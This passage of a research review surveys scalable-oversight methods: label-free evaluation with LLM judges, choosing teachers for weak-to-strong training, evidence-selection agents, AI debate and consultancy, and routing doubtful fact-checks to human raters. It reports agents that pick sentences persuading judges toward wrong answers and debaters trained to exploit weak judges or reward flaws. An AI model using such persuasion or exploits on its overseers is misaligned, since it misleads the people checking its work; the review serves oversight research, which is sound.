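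An analyst may only need to know what share of a system's answers is correct, not which verdicts are right. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that without further assumptions the votes don't reveal that share either. The judges might vote on correct answers exactly as they do on incorrect ones, and then any share of correct answers, from none to all, would fit the observed votes. Assuming that correct answers get at least as many positive votes as incorrect ones doesn't help, because the two could still get equally many, and neither does collecting more data. Under these conditions, a method whose 95% confidence intervals are valid however the judges behave must return the useless interval from 0 to 100% at least nine times in ten.

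What does help is some outside knowledge of the judges' quality. Suppose that earlier tests with trusted labels established that a panel passes at least a share a of correct answers and rejects at least a share b of incorrect ones. If the panel passes a share w of the new answers, the share θ that is really correct satisfies

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a

With a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and w = 0.6, between 50% and 67% of the answers are correct, however strongly the judges' errors are related. Recording which model cast each vote also helps. When Chen and colleagues applied three models to toxic comments, using each model's own calibration gave an interval about half as wide as counting votes did. But the calibration from items that people could label must also hold for the items they couldn't.

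Dependence between judges can help reveal the true answer, as Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. In one of their examples, each judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the truth, so a single vote carries no information. But the judges tend to vote unanimously, either way, when the true answer is "yes", and their votes scatter when it is "no". A rule that treats the judges as independent cannot extract any information from the votes, however many there are. A rule that uses only the size of the majority, ignoring which side it is on, becomes almost perfectly accurate as the panel grows. Using that rule requires knowing beforehand that unanimity goes with "yes", because the votes could look the same if it went with "no". The paper also constructs a case where every judge is better than chance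 and the independence rule still gets a constant fraction of items wrong.

### Items that the judges never pass on

The selective labels problem also limits what experts can learn about the good items a selector missed. Chang and Zhang work through an invented conference with 1,000 submissions. Three AI reviewers send 200 papers to experts, who accept 120. Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 could be acceptable, so the reviewers found between 13% and 100% of the acceptable papers.

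Recording which reviewers nominated each paper narrows this down. Among the accepted papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewer 1 alone found 30, reviewer 2 alone found 30, and both found 6. Reviewer 2 therefore found 6 of reviewer 1's papers and missed 30. If the two worked independently, the same ratio should hold among the papers that reviewer 1 missed. Reviewer 2 found 30 of those, so another 150 remain that nobody found. Ecologists estimate fish populations from marked and recaptured fish in the same way. If reviewers tend to like the same papers, more than 150 remain, so the 120 papers are at most 44% of the acceptable ones. A shared tendency is less of a problem here because its direction is known, so the estimate still gives a bound. The bound can fail if the reviewers specialise in different topics, because they then overlap less than independent reviewers would.

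To estimate the number of missed papers without such assumptions, experts must read some of the papers that the reviewers rejected. A random sample of 192 of the 800 gives that number to within 50 with 95% confidence, however many AI reviewers there are. This would use almost all of the conference's budget of 200 extra expert reviews.

### Ranking systems without labels

Sometimes the aim is only to find out which of several systems is best, for instance to choose a teacher. This is easier than measuring how good each one is. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that a single mediocre judge can be enough if it only passes or fails answers. Suppose the judge passes a share s of good answers and a share f of bad ones. A system whose answers are good with frequency π gets a pass rate of

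f + (s − f) × π

If judges pass right answers at rate s and wrong answers at a lower rate f, and both rates are the same for every system, a more accurate system always has a higher pass rate. With s = 0.7 and f = 0.4, a system that is right 80% of the time passes 64% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time passes 58% of the time. An observer who knows only the pass rates can rank the two systems correctly but cannot work out how accurate each one is.

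The important condition, called *constancy*, is that the judge treats all systems alike. Models may favour their own answers, so a weaker version allows a judge to behave differently when it scores itself. The ranking can still be recovered under this version if there are at least two judges and four systems. Neither version covers a judge that is lenient with one competitor's style.

With three or more grades, a judge's grades may not reveal which of two systems is better, even if the judge treats both systems alike. The paper proves this geometrically. With three grades, a system's average grades are a point inside a triangle whose corners are the judge's typical grades for truly poor, middling and good answers. Different triangles can enclose the same points. For example, suppose a judge gives system A 10% ones, 80% twos and 10% threes, and gives system B 40% ones, 30% twos and 30% threes.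 If the judge is accurate, A averages 2.0 and B averages 1.9. But if the judge marks half of the answers that deserve a 3 down to a 2, then A really has 20% threes and B has 60%, so the true averages are 2.1 for A and 2.2 for B. The observed grades are the same in both cases, but the better system is different. If one system gets mostly ones and the other mostly threes, however, no plausible judge would reverse their order.

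Vossler and colleagues therefore suggest a sensitivity analysis. Their statistical model lets the user vary how far the judge may depart from constancy and how well it tells grades apart, and see whether the ranking changes. In tests on five benchmarks, some rankings barely changed, but when the model allowed large departures from constancy, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 on MMLU Pro (multiple-choice questions) and 0.86 on Omni-MATH (competition problems).

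The method's main benefit is more realistic uncertainty estimates. On the science questions of GPQA, its 95% intervals contained a system's true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for intervals that account only for the limited number of questions. On Omni-MATH the figures were 74% and 37%, so even the wider intervals were too narrow there. The rankings improved little. On GPQA, averaging the judges' scores ranked the systems slightly better than the method did (a correlation of 0.922 with the true ranking, against 0.916).

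### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

Even a correct ranking of judges by accuracy can lead to the wrong choice of teacher when the labels are used to train a student. Suppose a teacher overrates long answers. Only a student that has access to length can learn this habit, and it can learn it in full. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) develops this observation into a theory of which teachers a given student should learn from.

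They assume that labels are numbers and that the student minimises squared error. In the main case, the student fits the best linear combination of a fixed set of features. Any error in the labels then splits into a part that these features can reproduce, which the student absorbs, and a remainder, which it filters out:

teacher's error = absorbed part + filtered part

student's error = absorbed part + A

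where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. A teacher with an error of 9, of which the student absorbs 1, is a better choice than a teacher with an error of 4 that the student absorbs completely. Training the student improves on the labels themselves only if the filtered part is larger than A. This is how a student can overtake its teacher in weak-to-strong training.

Li and Cai show that even unlimited unlabelled data cannot reveal the absorbed part, which depends on the truth. In their example, every case has three features, u, z and v, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. Teacher 1 labels each case 2u + z + v, and teacher 2 labels it −2u + z − v. In one world the true value is u/2 + v, and in the other it is −u/2 − v. When all three features are +1, the teachers give 4 and −2 in either world, while the truth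 is 1.5 in the first and −1.5 in the second.

Whoever trains the student sees the features, both teachers' labels and every student that could result from them. All of these are identical in the two worlds, but the mean squared errors are not:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1's own labels | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2's own labels | 11.25 | 3.25 |
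| Student trained on teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student trained on the best mixture | 2 | 2 |
| Best weights for teachers 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Training on teacher 1 gives worse results than using its labels directly in world 1, and better results in world 2. Without trusted labels, any procedure for deciding which world we are in will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Not knowing the best mixture of teachers does less harm. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, only 0.25 above the best, and no procedure without trusted labels can guarantee a lower error. Averaging the teachers is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who has no trusted labels and distrusts both teachers.

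### How many anchor labels close the gap

Very little information is missing in this example. When two candidate students are compared, the difference between their mean squared errors is

mean(s₁²) − mean(s₂²) − 2 × mean(truth × (s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are their predictions. Unlabelled data supply the first two terms. The last is a single average, and anchor labels can estimate it: multiply each trusted label by the gap between the two predictions, and take the mean. Mixing the labels of m teachers requires at most m − 1 such averages, however large the student is.

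Li and Cai prove that n randomly chosen anchors keep the expected extra error, compared with the best weights, below

v² × d / n

where d is the number of unresolved directions, at most m − 1, and v² is a bound on the mean square of a trusted label. They also prove that in the worst case no method can do much better, apart from a constant factor. In the two-world example d is 1 and v² is 2.25, so ten anchors guarantee an extra error of at most 0.225, already less than the 0.25 from equal weights. (Anyone who knew that only these two worlds were possible would need just one exact label.) With five teachers and labels scaled so that v² is 1, a hundred anchors keep the extra error below 0.04.

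Knowing how the teachers learned can reduce d. If each teacher is a regression on a known list of features, fitted to the truth, its labels reveal the part of the truth that those features can express. The part that no teacher's features can express stays hidden, but it matters only where the students' predictions overlap with it. If the overlap is the same for all students, it cancels out of every comparison, and the best weights can be found without any anchors. If there is no overlap, one can also tell whether training the student beats using the labels directly. In simulations, the extra error grew in proportion to d, as the theory predicts. But nobody has such equations for a language model, and unlabelled data can't confirm that an assumed equation is right.

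A variant of the independence assumption behind the three-judge formula is that each teacher's label is a multiple of the truth plus an error unrelated to the *other* teachers' students. Under this assumption, three or more teachers are enough to determine everything about the best weights except one number. No amount of unlabelled data can determine that number, so estimating it takes a few anchors.

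Deciding whether to train at all takes more anchors. The number needed depends on how far apart the two options are, and halving the difference quadruples the number. It also depends on how many separate decisions the same anchors must support. In one simulation, about 100 anchors were enough when all the decisions were really the same one, but when the decisions were independent, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256.

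Li and Cai tested their new theory only on synthetic data. It covers squared error and one fixed linear learner, such as a simple layer trained on top of a frozen model. The theory relies on this restriction because it makes training on a mixture of labels equivalent to mixing the trained students. Full fine-tuning of a language model breaks this equivalence, as does adjusting the training settings for each mixture. In a constructed group of teachers with structured errors, accuracy and value to the student correlated at only 0.34, but Li and Cai leave open how often real teachers have errors like these.

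Random anchors can also miss rare cases. If one case in a hundred belongs to a type on which all the teachers fail, a random sample of 100 anchors has a 37% chance of including no cases of that type. The guarantee for the average error still holds, since rare cases add little to the average unless the mistakes on them are large. An overseer who cares most about a rare but serious failure would have to look for it deliberately.

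## Simulated oversight: models select evidence and a judge decides

Researchers study evidence selection under controlled conditions by asking a judge questions about a text, hiding some or all of the text, and letting a model or a person choose which passages to reveal. They use the correct answers only for scoring, to measure how often the selected evidence leads the judge toward or away from the correct answer.

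### Sentences that convince a judge

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) used RACE and DREAM, two sets of reading exams written for Chinese students of English. RACE questions have four possible answers and DREAM questions have three. The teachers who wrote the exams made the wrong answers plausible, so a selector can often find something in the text to support a wrong answer.

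The researchers first trained a judge model to answer such questions, using labelled examples. They then gave each possible answer its own *evidence agent*, a selector that tries to raise the judge's confidence in that answer. If E is the set of sentences chosen so far, the agent for answer i adds the sentence s that maximises

p(answer i | E and s, the question, the options)

where p is the judge's probability. The correct answer appears nowhere in this formula, and the agent for a wrong answer follows the same procedure as the agent for the right one.

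A *search agent* tries every sentence on the judge and keeps the one that works best. A *learned agent* is a second model, trained to predict how each sentence will affect the judge's output. Once trained, it chooses sentences without running the judge. The judges ranged from word-matching programs to two sizes of BERT, an early language model. Given the whole text, the word-matching programs answered about a third of the RACE questions correctly, and the two BERT models answered 65% and 69% correctly.

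To measure persuasiveness, the researchers showed a judge one sentence and counted how often it chose the agent's answer. With no sentence, the rate on RACE is 25%, because each of the four answers takes a turn as the agent's answer and the judge can only choose one of them. With a sentence from the best learned agents, judge models that the agents had not trained on chose the agent's answer more than 46% of the time. The sentences also worked on people, who answered 100 of the RACE questions:

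| Sentence shown to people | Chose the agent's answer when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% | 25.0% |
| Picked by other people | 75.1% | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| Picked by a search agent (smaller BERT) | 68.4% | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| Picked by the best learned agent (same judge) | 74.6% | 31.1% | 42.0% |

As expected, every agent was most convincing to the judge it had targeted, because it maximises that judge's probabilities, including mistaken ones. Search agents had the largest advantage with their own judge, since they test each sentence on it directly and will keep one that works only because of a quirk in that judge. For example, one question asked for the former name of Yueyang Tower, which was South Tower. Search agents found sentences that made the judge choose "Xianmei Tower" or "Sanzui Tower", although the text uses those names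 only for nearby pavilions.

Quirks like these are hard to predict, so a learned agent may miss them and choose sentences that other readers also find convincing. Perez and colleagues suggest this is why the learned agent persuaded more people than the search agent on RACE. On DREAM the two did about equally well (50.0% and 50.5%), possibly because the learned agent had far less training data.

### Persuasive evidence for wrong answers

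The 46% measures influence, and a judge can only reach it by making mistakes. A judge who always found the truth would choose the agent's answer 25% of the time, since one answer in four is right. Even if the judges chose the agent's answer every time it was right, a rate of 46% means they also chose it at least (4 × 46 − 100) / 3 = 28% of the time when it was wrong.

When people judged, the best learned agent raised acceptance of right answers from 52.5% to 74.6%, but it also roughly doubled acceptance of wrong ones. Right answers have an advantage because they are easier to support. But if an AI gives a wrong answer and a selector then picks the most persuasive evidence for it, the overseer becomes more likely to accept the mistake.

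A more persuasive selector can leave people less well informed. On DREAM, a search agent that targeted the larger BERT model persuaded people slightly more often than one that targeted the smaller model (52.3% against 50.5%). The increase came from wrong answers, for which it was more persuasive (38.7% against 34.6%), while it was less persuasive for right answers. When people saw the sentences selected for all the answers together, they answered correctly 75.0% of the time with the larger model's selections and 83.8% with the smaller model's.

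An obvious remedy is to show the evidence for every answer. In one RACE question, about the cause of many big fires, each agent selected a sentence that led people to its answer. People who saw all four sentences correctly chose carelessness. Over the 100 RACE questions, people who read only the agents' sentences (about 3 instead of 18) were right up to 73.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for those who read the whole text.

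Much of this benefit came simply from seeing relevant sentences. When a simple program picked the sentences most similar to the question, without using the answers, people reached 69.7% accuracy on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM. The DREAM result was better than with the larger BERT model's competing selections but worse than with the smaller model's.

### Two sides that choose the quotations

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to supervise advanced AI. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. Each system can improve its chance of winning by revealing a passage that weakens the other's case. The proposal relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

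The early tests used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had 14 freelance writers argue for right or wrong answers and attach short passages, with a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the whole story. With the story alone, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Adding the selected passages raised this to 72–74%, but adding both the passages and the arguments raised it only to 68–72%. Judges also tended to favour the side that showed more passages.

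The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). This time, 16 judges picked for their accuracy had up to five minutes per judgement. With only the story and the passages, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

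Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judges, who saw only the arguments and the quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Software marked each quotation as verbatim. Most of the debaters belonged to a university debating team. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one debater argues alone, for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), though the researchers collected some of the debates and consultancies at different times.

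Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), but their judges did worse. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A debate opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had not made good use of the available evidence.

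When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as the humans had, and it often repeated itself. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from GPT-4-Turbo by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. The judges again could not see the story.

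| Who chose the quotations | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | A model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that persuasiveness can be a useful target if the other side is equally persuasive. In consultancy, let r be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and w the share of wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then

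(r + 1 − w) / 2

A more persuasive consultant can raise both r and w, and if the consultant always wins, the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%. When the researchers made consultants more persuasive, w rose faster than r, so accuracy fell. In a debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so accuracy rises only if extra skill helps the right side more. Extra skill did help the right side more on these stories. The researchers optimised the debaters for the judge's approval, which requires no labels, and the judge's accuracy rose. Testing whether the same is true in other subjects requires labels.

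Model judges who saw only the quotations were much more accurate than those who saw quotations with arguments, and those who saw only arguments did worst. This fits the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which passages helped and arguments did not. It is still unclear how much the contest itself contributes. Judges without help saw no quotations, and judges in consultancy saw quotations from only one side. Neither comparison includes a neutral selector, such as the program that matched sentences to the question and did almost as well as competing agents on RACE.

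*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the main debater and equal or weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only on reading tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and even there it did no better than letting the judge read the article. On the other tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, it made little or no difference.

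This suggests that debate helped mainly by passing on hidden information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 report, notes that these experiments have a related limit because hiding a text from the judge doesn't reduce the judge's ability to reason. The experiments therefore simulate an overseer who lacks information but could use it well. They provide less evidence about an overseer who couldn't follow the argument even with every document.

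Consultancy is also an unusual baseline, because real AI systems don't argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) nevertheless likens it to ordinary use, where a person questions a single model about its answer. Kenton and colleagues tested a more realistic version, in which the consultant chose its own answer. Judges were as easily convinced when the choice was wrong as when it was right. When the model had to defend its choice against an opponent, judges rejected wrong choices much more often and right choices slightly more often.

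### Supported claims and true claims

Before these debates, developers trained models to quote their sources. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and collect quotations for its answers (*WebGPT*, 2021). People used those quotations to compare answers, and their preferences guided the training. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained DeepMind's GopherCite to attach word-for-word quotations to its answers (*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*, 2022). Raters judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

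Many chatbots now cite sources, so the two systems are mainly of historical interest, but the difficulty they raised remains. Menick and colleagues warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. Software can check that a quotation is genuine, and a reader who has the quotation can often judge whether it supports the claim. To know whether the claim is true, the reader must also know that the source is right and that the selector has not left out anything that would change the conclusion.

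One question from the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues shows that a genuine quotation may do little to settle which answer is right. The judge must decide what an alien ship that has captured some people is most concerned about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer who had to defend the wrong answer took this as a sign that the masters were bounty hunters, though the story never mentions bounty hunters.

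An opponent can point out that kind of leap or quote a passage that contradicts it, but an opponent who trusts the same unreliable source will not correct the source's errors. The experiments with stories could not show this weakness, because whatever a story says counts as true when answering the question. Jain and colleagues also tried a debate display with raters who check facts on the web, and those raters cannot assume that their sources are true.

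Verified quotations were also essential to the good results. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had never read the real one could not tell. They suggest that in mathematics or physics, debaters might need to present simulation output or experimental data instead.

### Debate experiments in 2025 and 2026

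By 2026, researchers could use much stronger debaters and no longer had to hide a text to create a knowledge gap between the debaters and the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Neither debater had a private source. The judges were people without expertise in the subject, who chose between two statements before and after reading a debate.

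With debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while with consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This result is encouraging but weaker than it first appears, because the debate group started below chance. If its judges had guessed at random after the debate, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages also imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be chance.

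Verdicts given with high confidence were more often right. Across this debate condition and another in which people also discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of the verdicts after the debate were right. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. An overseer who needs a reliable verdict on every case would gain little from keeping only the confident ones.

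Model judges benefited less. The larger commercial models were already right 85–93% of the time before the debate, which left little room for improvement. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that when no information is hidden, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

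A weak judge may have trouble following a debate between two skilled models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models instead work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the models, this method did 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for stronger judges. Cooperation does not help expose errors that both models share.

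The method may also work less well on stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 results on four oversight games, including debate and detecting backdoors in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system became more capable.

The experiments with quotations mostly prompted existing models, but other researchers have trained models to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models learned by arguing against copies of themselves. One test used a single turn, so the judge saw the same format whether the arguments came from two debaters or two separate consultants. The judge was still more accurate with the models trained to debate, apparently because competition during training had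 taught them to produce arguments that made the right answer easier to recognise.

Training also gives a model many chances to learn what the judge will wrongly accept. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy in mathematics by training debaters with a weaker model as the judge, but that the debaters also learned to exploit that judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that models exploited flaws in the reward less under debate training than under ordinary training on AI feedback.

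The recent work therefore makes a better case for debate as a training method than the early experiments could, but it adds less to the evidence on selected quotations. Carro and colleagues tested arguments that the judges could not check against a source, so the case for showing judges quotations selected by opposing sides still depends mainly on reading tasks and models from 2023 and 2024.

### Models in place of human judges

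Using models as judges allowed Kenton and colleagues to run an experiment of about five million model calls, whereas Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements and based their main comparison on 953 of them. However, results from model judges may not all carry over to human judges.

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, both people and models judged most accurately with debate, followed by consultancy and then no help. But consultancy raised the model's accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 18 for people, so a researcher who tested only the model would have thought a single adviser almost useless. Letting the judge ask questions during a debate made no difference to people's accuracy but reduced the models'.

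The models also had weaknesses that could distort a comparison between selectors. They preferred longer arguments, even bad ones, and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. They were overconfident, while people in the same debates were underconfident. Some gave weight to quotations the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. A selector tuned on such a judge could score well by producing long arguments or false quotations. The researchers limited the length of arguments and ran each debate in both orders to reduce these effects.

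Simulating a person's mistaken beliefs is harder still. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic. These copies were right only 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. They may have stayed wrong because they were following their instructions, so the result is poor evidence that people with false beliefs would resist correction.

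A model judge is most informative when the real overseer will be the same model, used in the same way. When it stands in for people, it can help identify selectors that fail even in a simple setting, or choose the few methods to test in an expensive human trial. Using several unrelated judges is safer than using one. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, the learned agent that persuaded people most often on RACE was also among the most convincing to judge models it had not targeted, while search agents did best on the judge they could query.

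## Trials with human raters: showing people AI-selected evidence

In most of the debate experiments, judges relied on others to reveal a hidden text, but people who check an AI's factual claims can usually look things up themselves. An AI assistant can still save them work by searching the web and picking quotations. It normally produces a verdict too, so somebody has to decide whether to show it to the raters. Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of displaying the same assistant's work, and other researchers have studied how seeing an AI's answers affects people.

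### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

The trials by Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating became the gold label.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times for each sentence, and an average of about 33 runs passed an automatic format check. Only these counted towards the majority verdict and the AI's confidence in it. With 33 valid runs and the cut-off of 0.62, the AI's verdict would stand if 21 runs agreed, but people would rate the sentence if only 20 did.

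The AI alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Unaided raters from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. Letting people decide the doubtful sentences and the AI the rest gave 89.3%, better than the AI alone (p = 0.012). The gain comes from a simple relationship:

gain over the AI alone = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on them)

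People received 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. Their majority votes were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so using the votes raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points (0.146 × 10.8). People were less accurate than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the doubtful sentences.

In a later trial, raters also saw the assistant's search results and quotations. Their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

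This kind of routing can't correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280. The other 125 never reached a person, so even perfect raters could have raised the combined accuracy to only 93.5%.

Two later studies found it harder to gain anything from routing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on science, long texts, web facts and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions, over the model alone. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

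The formula suggests why. On a test set of 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the majority vote of people was right 35.2% of the time, so sending all of these questions to people would not have improved accuracy. On the three deception tasks, the model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

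In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which people and models were more evenly matched. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, such as statements by possibly deceptive models and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority vote of three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the majority vote was right and Sonnet was wrong, so a router that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have reached 78.0%.

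Real routers fell far short of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Combined accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source, even though they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

The difference from the first study may come partly from how the researchers set their thresholds. Jain and colleagues chose theirs on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, whereas the two later groups fitted theirs on separate items. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 gave gains in the first study, so one lucky choice is unlikely to explain the whole result. Fact-checking also suits this approach, because a patient rater with a search engine can often settle a question the AI was unsure about.

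### What to show with the evidence

To compare displays, Jain and colleagues divided a pool of raters into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output. All of them could research the sentences online. The main results for the 280 doubtful sentences, scored by individual ratings, include:

| Shown to raters | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
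|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(A figure caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but only the appendix's 67.3% fits the other two numbers in that row. The 45% is a calculation from the rest of its row.)

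Quotations raised raters' accuracy by 8 points when the AI's verdict was right (p = 0.009) and did not detectably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but it led to over-reliance, which lowered accuracy by about 16 points when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance (p = 0.042). A verdict alone did not clearly cause over-reliance, although accuracy was somewhat lower when the verdict was wrong.

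Quotations were harmless when the AI's verdict was wrong, although they came from a run that had reached that verdict. This may be because a quotation can contain the fact that refutes the verdict. For example, the assistant might wrongly reject the claim about vitamin C in strawberries because an article puts the content as low as 5 mg per 100 g. A rater who reads the quotation also sees that the article's range goes up to 50 mg, and might look for another source.

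Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right and didn't check whether the quotations were sound. The sentences with wrong verdicts therefore include some with sound quotations, so the trial does not show that raters can resist misleading ones. Only about 111 sentences had wrong verdicts, which is too few to rule out a modest harm.

The overall advantage of quotations is less certain than the pattern in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. Quotations without a verdict did significantly better than only two of the other displays, the verdict with a confidence score and the pair of opposing outputs. They were not significantly better than the full output. However, the paper cites earlier fact-checking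 research by Si and others (2023) in which showing retrieved passages also avoided over-reliance.

### Practice and pay

The quotations can't account for all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because some of the 264 raters in the trial that produced the 91.3% had already practised. That trial was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from raters in the first wave of trials.

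In a third wave, unaided raters were individually right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave, possibly because they had more practice. This was slightly higher than the 73.3% that less practised raters had reached with quotations. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. When the raters' majority votes were combined with the AI, accuracy was 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, reduced their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

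Experienced raters may have learned to find the same sources on their own. Some may also have seen the sentences before, because every wave used the same set. In either case, an organisation that tests a display on new recruits could easily overestimate how much it will help them a few months later.

Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters were more accurate with the bonus than without it on sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%, p = 0.049), though not clearly more accurate overall. Among raters offered the bonus, accuracy was 72.4% with quotations and 68.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them, so a lack of incentive doesn't fully explain the over-reliance.

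Raters also took longer with every display than they did unaided. Search results on their own took the most time, possibly because raters read through them when they had nothing else to go on. Selecting quotations may therefore save time compared with showing everything the assistant found.

### When raters see candidate answers

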